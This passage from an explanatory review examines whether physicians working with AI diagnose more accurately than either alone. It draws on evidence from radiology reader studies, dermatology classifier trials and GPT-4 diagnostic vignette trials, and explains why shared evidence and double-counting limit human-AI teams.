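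A second judgment can add a lot when it rests on different evidence. In an example from the paper, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a physician and an AI each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A flag from either one alone means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same patient using separate evidence, the chance is 83%. If the AI has only re-read the X-ray that the physician used, its agreement adds much less.

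The human in the model makes a mistake called correlation neglect, treating the AI's advice as if it came from entirely separate evidence. For example, a physician suspects a disease because of a blood test and becomes more certain when the AI agrees. If the AI also relied on that test, the physician has counted it twice. Experiments have measured this double-counting among radiologists.

In the model, the quality of a judgment is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Suppose that the human's evidence has a precision of 1, the AI's has a precision of 3, and background knowledge that everyone has adds 1. A quarter of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's. AI alone then has an average squared error of 0.250. A human who allows correctly for the overlap lowers the error to 0.245, a reduction of only 2%. One who counts the overlap twice raises it to 0.260, because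 double-counting adds more error than the human's extra knowledge removes.

In this model, advice always helps the human if less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the human's, and the team is the best option until the AI is precise enough to do better alone. With an overlap of a quarter and the other values unchanged, that happens once the AI's precision is about 2.6 times the human's.

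When the overlap is two thirds, advice from a weak AI makes the human's judgment worse, because it contains little new evidence and the human overreacts to it. The team is the best option only while the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the human's. Above that range, AI alone is best. If the overlap exceeds three quarters, the team is never the best option, and AI alone is best whenever it is more accurate than the human.

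In this model, automation always becomes more accurate than AI assistance once the AI is precise enough. That conclusion depends on assuming that people do not get better at using AI. If people allowed perfectly for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, removing them would never improve accuracy. Amin and colleagues suggest that training, or displays that separate new evidence from evidence the human already has, could delay the switch to automation.

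Amin and colleagues also assume that the overlap stays about the same as AI improves, because better systems take in more evidence from the same sources. Giving an AI access to new records or sensors could increase or decrease the overlap. They have not measured overlap in any profession, so their model explains why assistance can stop being useful but does not predict when that will happen in a given field.

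People also have to judge how reliable the AI is, which is hard when new versions appear often. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone unsure of an AI's quality can be certain that using its advice will be better than deciding alone. If the human's and the AI's errors are negatively correlated, it is enough to believe that the AI has some minimum skill. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a worse human, and Byun and Wilder describe relying on the AI in that case as a step towards automation.

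Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting questions and social science studies. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed lowered the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

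## Radiologists reading images with AI

Radiology allows a direct test of how well experts use AI advice. Many systems give the probability that a finding is present, and radiologists can state their own probability with and without seeing the AI's. Researchers can then compare how much radiologists changed their estimates with how much they should have.

### How a radiologist's probability should change

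Radiologists can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much an AI's score should change their estimate. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Suppose a radiologist studies an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The AI then gives a high score, and such scores are six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying 0.25 by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

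This answer is right only if the AI's score is independent of the evidence the radiologist used. Since they worked from the same X-ray, the likelihood ratio should be calculated from patients the radiologist considered equally likely to have pneumonia. Among patients this radiologist would put at 20%, high scores might be only twice as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. A high score would then raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, and the probability to 33%.

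When a radiologist and an AI rely on the same evidence, treating the AI's score as separate evidence can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have some condition and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. Compared with the 10% base rate, that score is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow and put the chance at 40%. The AI's score rests on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, so the right answer might be about 35%. A radiologist who treated the score as separate evidence would raise the estimate to 72%.

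To measure these mistakes, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper first circulated in 2023, describe a radiologist's final probability with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's score) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule gives full weight to both the AI (b = 1) and their own view (d = 1), and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the evidence the two share. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight relative to their own view, which the paper calls automation neglect. If that is their only mistake and d is still 1, they benefit from the AI, because their probability moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Double-counting shared evidence does more harm, because it can move the probability too far or in the wrong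 direction.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and 33 worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. They read X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system who might have had chest disease. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 system trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. Before starting, the radiologists read about the system's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

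The researchers had radiologists read X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's history added, or with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. CheXpert never used this history, which can change a diagnosis. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, and more likely to be cancer if not.

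The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read images from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and saw no patient twice. In the second, the 33 radiologists in Vietnam read images from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, 35 radiologists read images from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The last two versions compare the same radiologist's judgments of the same patient with and without the AI's score.

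Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai set the reference standard by reading every X-ray along with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest).

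AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's score with a radiologist's unaided reading reached 0.88. The radiologists therefore had some useful information that the AI lacked, but even using it ideally would have been only modestly better than using AI alone.

Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. It also slowed them by about 4%. Seeing the patient's history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

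The average effect of zero combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Seeing the AI's score made radiologists more accurate when it indicated that a finding was very unlikely, and less accurate when it was in the uncertain middle range. Where the score helped, AI alone was still more accurate than radiologists using it. On uncertain cases, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and they were most accurate without its score.

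Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight on the AI (b) at 0.26 and the weight on the radiologist's own view (d) at 0.88. The formula fitted best under the assumption that radiologists treated the AI's score as separate evidence. With these weights, the radiologist in the example above would move from 40% to about 50%, although the right answer was 35%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which includes a reanalysis of data from the same radiologists, also found that people gave AI advice too little weight.

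The table groups the radiologists' assessments by comparing the AI's score, treated as separate evidence, with what the score adds after shared evidence is removed. Error is the distance between the stated probability and the reference standard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the AI's score adds after allowing for shared evidence | Share of assessments | Actual change in error with AI | Change with correct updating |
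|---|---|---|---|
| At least as much as it seems to | 25% | -0.095 | -0.208 |
| Less than it seems to | 52% | +0.032 | -0.010 |
| Evidence in the opposite direction | 23% | +0.042 | -0.085 |

The three actual changes almost exactly cancel out when weighted by their shares. Correct updating would have reduced the radiologists' average error by about 0.08, or roughly a third.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, given the AI's score and a cost of $10 per human reading. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the best policy leaves almost every case to AI alone. If it costs far more, radiologists take part in about half of the cases but see the AI's score in only a few. They would see it in many more if they correctly combined it with their own reading of the X-ray.

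These results come from one older system that showed only probabilities, without marking the suspicious area. The reference standard is expert opinion, and the specialists had the patient's history while the AI did not. This probably makes AI alone look worse than it was. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, including when they kept only the cases on which the specialists were clear. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

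### Which radiologists gain

An average effect of zero could mean that AI changes little for anyone, or that it helps some radiologists and harms others. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied how 140 of the participants assessed 15 chest X-ray findings. AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from a 1.4-point reduction to a 1.3-point increase on a 100-point scale. Without AI, average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

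Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and earlier use of AI tools each failed to predict which radiologists would gain from AI assistance. When Yu and colleagues combined the three characteristics in one model, the radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and the rest by 0.09.

Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict the gain from AI either. A radiologist who is unlucky on one set of readings will usually do better on a second reading of the same cases, with or without help. If researchers use the same readings to measure both unaided skill and improvement, AI will therefore seem to help the weakest readers most. Yu and colleagues showed that this false pattern appears in their data and disappears when the two measurements come from different patients.

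Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were usually still more accurate with it. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a meta-analysis, similarly found that junior clinicians using AI remained less accurate than senior clinicians using it. Other studies found larger gains for less experienced readers, so the pattern may depend on the system and the task.

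The AI's accuracy mattered more. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by about 17 points, although such large mistakes were rare. Radiologists thus gave the AI too little weight overall but still followed some of its worst errors, so telling them to trust it more would not solve both problems.

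Radiologists may benefit more from AI if they know their own limits. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which found that radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. A hospital would have to measure how realistic those beliefs are, because it can't infer this from a radiologist's years of service. Yu and colleagues recommend testing how each radiologist responds to a system before deciding whether to provide it.

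### Prostate scans and reluctance to change a diagnosis

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used biopsy results as the reference standard, whereas the chest X-ray experiment used a panel's opinion. Eight practising radiologists from the US and Europe looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer and outlined any suspicious area.

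In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed 75 patients without AI, then saw the AI's answer and made a final diagnosis. At least 30 days later, they learned how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been. In the second study, they then read 100 scans with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty scans appeared in both studies. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| Scans | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
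|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all 75 | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second study, all 100 | Not tested | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| The 50 shared scans, first study | 62.5% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| The 50 shared scans, second study | Not tested | 64.7% | 70.0% |

The team was more accurate than the radiologists alone but less accurate than the AI alone. The gap between the team and the AI was statistically significant on the full set of 100 scans and on the shared scans in both studies, but not on the full set of 75. These tests probably understate the uncertainty because they repeatedly draw samples of 400 readings, although the AI gave only 75 or 100 separate answers.

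On the 50 scans used in both studies, radiologists did no better after learning the results than before. Assisted accuracy was higher in the second study as a whole, but so was the AI's own accuracy, because the new scans were easier for it.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to radiologists relying too little on the AI. In the first study, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on about 23 of the 75 scans and changed their diagnosis on only 5 of these. When they kept their own answer, they were right 44% of the time, slightly less often than the AI. In the second study, they overrode the AI on about 22 of the 100 scans and were right on 35% of those, or about 8 correct overrides and 14 incorrect ones. This difference accounts for the 6-point gap between the team and AI alone.

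Some individual radiologists using AI did better than the AI alone. A majority vote of all eight assisted radiologists also beat the AI in the first study, where the vote was 73.3% correct, but not in the second, where it was 75.0% correct. Pooling eight opinions differs from giving one radiologist the final say, and few hospitals could afford to have eight radiologists read every scan.

Reluctance to follow AI may fade with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of its warnings, while others accepted nearly all of them. Patient mortality did not change. Agreement does not show who was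 right, so the radiologists may have learned to trust an accurate system or begun checking it less carefully.

### AI alone against radiologists in 2025 and 2026

The strongest recent evidence that AI alone can beat assisted radiologists also concerns prostate MRI. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested 61 readers from 17 countries on scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had clinically significant cancer. Each reader judged 60 scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. They also knew each patient's age and level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker for prostate cancer.

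Twilt and colleagues tested an AI system on patients from an international competition. The system combined the competition's five best entries. The area under the ROC curve was 0.882 for readers alone, 0.916 for readers with AI and 0.947 for AI alone. AI raised the area by 0.053 for less experienced readers and by 0.018 for experts. These figures do not show how using AI alone would change the number of cancers a clinic finds or false alarms it raises. Twilt and colleagues note that the system's performance in other groups of patients remains an open question.

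An AI's accuracy can drop sharply at a new hospital. In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026), the AI detected 95% of cancers, compared with 68% for five radiologists. But the AI and the radiologists judged different patients, and the AI's figure comes from only 21 cancers. On scans from an outside dataset, the AI's area under the ROC curve was about 0.49, no better than guessing.

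*Multimodal MRI-Ultrasound AI for Prostate Cancer Detection Outperforms Radiologist MRI Interpretation* (2025) compares AI with radiologists' readings from routine care, which is closer to practice than a reader study. However, the AI used ultrasound images as well as MRI, while the radiologists' readings were of the MRI. All the patients in the comparison later had their prostates removed, so they were not typical of men having a first scan.

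On brain tumour scans, AI alone again outperformed radiologists assisted by AI. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for 11 radiologists and an AI model. Radiologists alone scored 69.8%, radiologists with AI 74.3% and AI alone 82.4%. The researchers also gave the radiologists' input to the model and let it make the final judgment, which raised the score to 84.1%. The extra 1.7 points are well within the margin of error for AI alone, but the result suggests that radiologists can contribute useful information and still lower accuracy when they have the final say.

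In the pooled studies of fractures on computed tomography (CT) scans, AI alone and readers with AI were about equally accurate. On chest X-rays, *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary that opposes fully autonomous medical AI, credits a commercial system called ChestLink with 99.9% sensitivity. This figure does not show that the system is better than a radiologist, because it does not account for false alarms.

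The available reader studies of prostate and brain tumour MRI contradict the claim that giving one radiologist the final word improves accuracy. On chest X-rays, AI alone beat most radiologists on two broad findings, but radiologists were better on the cases where the AI was uncertain. None of these studies tested whether AI could take over all the work of reading a scan.

### The exception for radiology

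In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, 2026), Emanuel and colleagues argue that AI alone will probably outperform physicians using AI in several kinds of medical reasoning. But according to epocrates' summary for clinicians, *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they consider radiology the one field where collaboration works best, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there.

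AI alone has outperformed radiologists in several reader studies, but usually on one question and often with patients similar to those in its training data. The prostate system whose performance fell to chance on outside scans shows why AI that outperforms radiologists at one hospital may not do so at the next. A hospital that removed its radiologists would need evidence from its own patients and scanners.

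Radiologists also have a broader task than CheXpert, which gives probabilities for 14 common findings. They are expected to report anything important on the image and interpret it in light of the patient's history. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the chest X-ray experiment, says in a Radiological Society of North America press release that the debate will change once AI can handle the range of tasks expected of a senior medical resident, a doctor near the end of specialist training. Rajpurkar thinks AI systems have not reached that point.

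Many reader studies show that AI helps radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues) pooled 23 studies of cancer diagnosis published up to February 2024. With AI, sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. There were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the full review. The benefit varies by task. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis on three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant improvement when radiologists used AI.

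But these gains show only that radiologists do better with AI than without it. AI's failure to beat radiologists reliably does not imply that the two work best together. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked, yet seeing the AI's scores did not make them more accurate on average. The evidence for the exception therefore shows the limits of current AI systems more clearly than it shows that radiologists can correct those systems' errors.

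## Dermatologists and skin cancer classifiers

One of the best-known results in favour of human-AI teams is from *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), which reported that good AI support made diagnosis more accurate than either AI or physicians alone. Later papers repeat the claim. *Man, Machine, or Both*, a commentary on skin examination, says, "The machine did not win. The partnership did." The figures in the 2020 study support the claim for groups of readers whose votes were combined with the AI's output by a formula, but not for a single physician who sees the AI's answer and then decides.

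### The 2020 study

The 302 readers came from 41 countries and included 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. They diagnosed dermoscopic images (close-up photographs taken through a lighted magnifying lens), each showing one of seven kinds of pigmented lesion. The study counted three kinds as malignant: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, and a class combining actinic keratoses (sun-damage lesions that can become cancer) with very early carcinomas. The benign kinds were moles, benign keratoses, dermatofibromas and vascular lesions.

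Readers worked through batches of 28 images, four of each kind. They diagnosed each image alone and then again with one of four forms of support:

- the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses
- the AI's probability that the lesion was malignant
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the AI had found in a database
- the share of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis.

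Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's seven probabilities. Seeing earlier readers' votes also helped, but seeing the malignancy probability or the similar images did not.

AI alone correctly classified 80.3% of the images in a public test set, more than half of which showed moles. Readers saw equal numbers of each kind of lesion, so the AI's average accuracy across the seven kinds, 77.7%, is the fairer comparison. By that measure, individual readers with AI were clearly more accurate than they were without it, but only about as accurate as AI alone.

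The claim that human-AI teams beat both humans alone and AI alone comes from a separate analysis of pooled votes on 600 images. Tschandl and colleagues repeatedly drew three to five readers' answers at random and took the most common one. Single readers were right 64.8% of the time, these groups 73.7% and AI alone 76.9%. Averaging the group's votes with the AI's probabilities raised accuracy to 81.0%. So the readers' answers contained information that the AI lacked, but the final answer came from a formula that needed several readers for every image.

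The equal mix of lesions also affects the size of the gain. Accuracy rose most, by 31.5 points, on actinic keratoses and early carcinomas. This class made up a seventh of each batch, so it accounts for about a third of the average gain, but it made up only 3% of the images in the study's test set. The same AI might help less in a clinic with a more usual mix of lesions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (Maron et al., 2020) tested individual dermatologists with and without AI on a simpler question, whether a lesion was a melanoma or a mole. Twelve dermatologists each judged 100 images. They were right 65.0% of the time without AI and 73.6% with it, while AI alone was right 81.9% of the time.

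### Gains by experience

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies of clinicians diagnosing skin cancer with and without AI and pooled results from 10 of them. The table shows the averages. A study can appear in more than one row.

| Clinicians | Studies | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
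|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 74.8% | 81.1% | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| Dermatologists | 7 | 81.8% | 86.5% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 6 | 77.8% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| Other medical professionals | 4 | 66.3% | 79.3% | 70.1% | 80.9% |

Clinicians outside dermatology gained most, as expected when the AI is much more accurate than the clinician using it. With AI, they did about as well as dermatologists did without it. In nine of the 12 studies, the same clinician judged each case first without AI and then with it, so part of the gain may come from taking a second look.

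The meta-analysis cannot show whether teams beat AI alone, because it did not pool results for AI alone. Krakowski and colleagues cite the 2020 study as evidence that clinicians with AI surpass either clinicians or AI alone, but do not mention that this result came from pooled votes.

### Accuracy across skin tones

An AI system that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still widen the gap in how accurately physicians diagnose patients with different skin tones. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians on 364 photographs, most of which showed inflammatory diseases rather than cancer. Physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw the AI's suggestion and could add it to their list, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it.

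Without AI, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of images and primary-care physicians for 19%. Both groups scored about 4 points lower on dark skin than on light skin. On the eight main diseases in the test, the AI raised the accuracy of the leading diagnosis from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care physicians. However, it widened the gap between light and dark skin by about 5 points among primary-care physicians, while Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary-care physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so use the AI's suggestions less effectively.

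AI alone was right 47% of the time. It chose from only nine categories, while physicians did not know which diseases to expect, so the figure is weak evidence of who is better at diagnosis. But physicians would have scored close to the AI if they had made its every suggestion their leading diagnosis. For a second version, the researchers corrected enough of the AI's errors to raise its accuracy to 84%, yet primary-care physicians using it reached only about 31%. The researchers had not told them how accurate either version was.

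### Prospective studies

In a prospective study, researchers collect diagnoses as patients come in, instead of using old images. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found 11 such studies of melanoma published up to July 2025. On average, dermatologists alone (78.6% sensitivity, 75.3% specificity) performed about as well as AI alone (80.9% sensitivity, 75.6% specificity). Only one study reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists using AI.

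That study, *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler, Blum and colleagues, 2023), covered all three conditions. During skin cancer screenings, 22 dermatologists picked out 228 suspicious lesions, of which 38 were melanomas and 190 were harmless moles. They judged each lesion, saw the score that a commercial AI system gave its image, and judged it again. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

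| Condition | Melanomas found (of 38) | False alarms (of 190 moles) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 53 | 74.1% |
| AI alone | 31 | 21 | 87.7% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 38 | 31 | 86.4% |

The team was slightly less accurate overall than AI alone, but it found seven melanomas that the AI missed, at the cost of ten more false alarms. Most patients would accept that exchange, since an undetected melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually leads to a minor operation. If the team and the AI were equally good at finding melanomas, a seven-to-nothing split in either direction would happen by chance only about once in 64 times. (The 2026 review gives the team's sensitivity as 91.9%, but only the 100% in the original abstract fits the published accuracy.)

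This is better evidence for giving dermatologists the final say than the 2020 study provides, but it has two weaknesses. First, the AI called a lesion malignant at a score of 0.5 or more, and a lower threshold might have caught the seven melanomas without a dermatologist, though how many extra false alarms it would have caused is unknown. Second, the dermatologists had examined the patients in person, while the AI saw only an image of each lesion, so the gain may come from the extra information. However, dermatologists also contributed by picking out all the lesions that the AI judged.

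More recent studies have compared AI with dermatologists but not with human-AI teams. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* covers 1,230 suspicious lesions at a UK National Health Service (NHS) trust that began using AI in November 2024. The AI's sensitivity was 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, but only 46.5% of its warnings were correct, compared with 62.1% of theirs.

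The result depends on both the physicians' experience and the choice of AI system. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports on a study by Anriot and colleagues in which 652 physicians diagnosed standardised cases between March 2023 and August 2025. Physicians with more than ten years of dermoscopy experience named the specific disease with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for a recent AI model called PanDerm and 56.7% for an older one (McNulty, 2026, *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*). AI did better than the physicians on the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions.

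### What photographs leave out

Dermatologists in a clinic can feel whether a lesion is rough or firm, ask whether it has changed, and compare it with the patient's other moles, but they can do none of this with a single photograph. Groh and colleagues add that a photograph also fixes the lighting and angle, and consider this one reason specialists scored so low in their experiment. An AI system could also use the patient's history and photographs of the rest of the skin, but information from touch is harder to supply.

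Some images may not contain enough information for anyone to diagnose them correctly. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) studies the errors that dermatologists and AI share, focusing on how difficult the images are. If both fail because an image is ambiguous, a second opinion on the same image will not help, but an examination or a biopsy might.

The choice of test images can favour either dermatologists or AI. The benign lesions in a biopsy-based test set are often ones that had already worried a doctor, which lowers dermatologists' measured specificity but may not lower the AI's as much. In one study in the 2026 review, surgeons removed every lesion, and the researchers counted a dermatologist's advice to remove a benign one as a false alarm. Dermatologists' specificity was 29.3%, compared with 78.8% and 75.3% for two AI systems. However, dermatologists found 96.6% of the melanomas,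 while the AI systems found 88.1% and 83.1%.

Case selection can also make the task too easy. Tschandl and colleagues excluded cases with ambiguous laboratory reports. When they tested the same AI on photographs patients had taken of their own skin, its share of correct specific diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. Some of those images were blurred or showed kinds of lesion missing from the AI's training data.

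### The form of advice and who it misleads

In the 2020 study, the AI's advice helped when it matched the decision readers had to make. A single probability of malignancy is little help in choosing among seven diagnoses, although it might help in deciding whether to operate. When the AI showed similar images, readers had to work out the diagnosis themselves. They spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the probabilities for the seven diagnoses, and increasingly ignored the images.

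The order of buttons on a screen can affect diagnostic accuracy. When Groh and colleagues moved the option to make the AI's suggestion the leading diagnosis from the top of the list to the bottom, physicians chose it less often, and the accuracy of the leading diagnosis was 12 points lower for dermatologists using AI and 7 points lower for primary-care physicians. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment on skin cancer diagnosis and found that dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice.

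To test the effect of a faulty system, Tschandl and colleagues showed 155 readers some images with AI output altered to favour a random wrong diagnosis, alongside others with genuine output. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with genuine output but fell 6.3 points below their unaided accuracy with faulty output. The faulty output misled readers at every level of experience.

AI alone would have been wrong on every altered image, so the readers still prevented many errors. Individual readers with AI were about as accurate as AI alone when the output was genuine, so even occasional faults of this kind would make the team more accurate overall than AI alone. Most real faults are less extreme, however. For example, the AI was still right on more than half of the patients' own photographs.

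Inexperienced readers changed their diagnosis after seeing the AI's output in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts. The inexperienced readers also tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis, even when they were confident. Experts gained from AI only when they were unsure. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI, but they did not test whether this would improve diagnoses. They also inferred confidence from how quickly a reader answered, which is a rough measure.

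Dermatologists can also be poor at telling good advice from bad. In the study by Maron and colleagues, when dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time and rejected the advice the other 61%. The published accuracies imply that when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they also rejected its advice about 54% of the time. To beat AI alone, they would have had to reject wrong advice about 2.6 times as often as right advice.

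Wrong suggestions did much less harm in the experiment by Groh and colleagues, where physicians replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases. They may have been cautious because they learned the correct answer after every image and could see how often the AI was wrong. That caution may also explain why they rejected so many correct suggestions from the version that was right 84% of the time.

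## Physicians using language models to diagnose

In most trials that measured AI alone, physicians using a language model did no better than the model by itself, even though they can examine its argument as well as its answer, which should make wrong advice easier to recognise. A language model can read a whole written case, suggest diagnoses, give reasons and reply to questions, whereas radiology software and skin classifiers answer narrow questions about an image. The trials all used written cases, not patients in a clinic, and averages pooled across them are too imprecise to replace examining each trial.

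### The 2024 trial of GPT-4

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 US physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 residents. The researchers randomly gave half access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, along with their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes.

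The vignettes describe real patients and come from a set of 105 that an earlier study had used to test diagnostic software. Nobody had published them, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Goh and colleagues left out very simple and very rare cases and replaced terms that would give the diagnosis away, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. Graders who did not know whether a physician had used GPT-4 scored every part of the answer. A plausible diagnosis earned a point even if it was wrong.

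The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval, −4 to 8), so the trial found no clear improvement from giving physicians GPT-4. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than physicians who used it.

### How far to trust the score for GPT-4 alone

GPT-4's 92% score is based on only 18 answers, three for each of the six vignettes. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30, so the true lead could be tiny or almost twice the estimate. This analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons in the paper. The interval also doesn't cover the comparison between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it, which matters most for the accuracy case.

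GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that Goh and colleagues wrote and refined over several attempts. Physicians wrote their own prompts without any training, so the advice they received may have been worse. The researchers did not grade that advice, so it is impossible to count how often physicians rejected good advice and how often they rejected bad advice.

The scoring may also favour a language model. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same rubric and describes it as a 19-point scale on which the final diagnosis and next steps account for only 4 points. The rest are for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A model can fill in every box at length within seconds, while a physician with about ten minutes per case may leave out a finding that seems too obvious to write down. Part of the gap may therefore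 reflect more complete answers rather than better diagnoses.

However, GPT-4 also scored high when Everett and colleagues tested a customised version on the same vignettes, with a different prompt and different graders. Its median score was 89.5%.

### A trial of treatment decisions

The same research group also tested GPT-4 on decisions about how to care for a patient. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through up to five vignettes that revealed information in stages. Such decisions often have no single right answer. If a scan happens to show a 2-centimetre lump in a lung, the best plan may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return for follow-up, but repeated scans for one with a short life expectancy.

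Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, physicians without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%. This time GPT-4 clearly helped the physicians, with an adjusted gain of 6.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone ran from a 9-point lead for GPT-4 alone to a 7-point lead for the physicians with GPT-4, so the trial can't show which was better.

Longer answers explain some of the gain. Each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, and adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. Graders gave credit for correct items but did not deduct points for wrong ones, which favors physicians who add GPT-4's suggestions to their own. A separate analysis found little difference in possible harm between the groups. Graders judged that 7.7% of answers from physicians with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from physicians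 without it.

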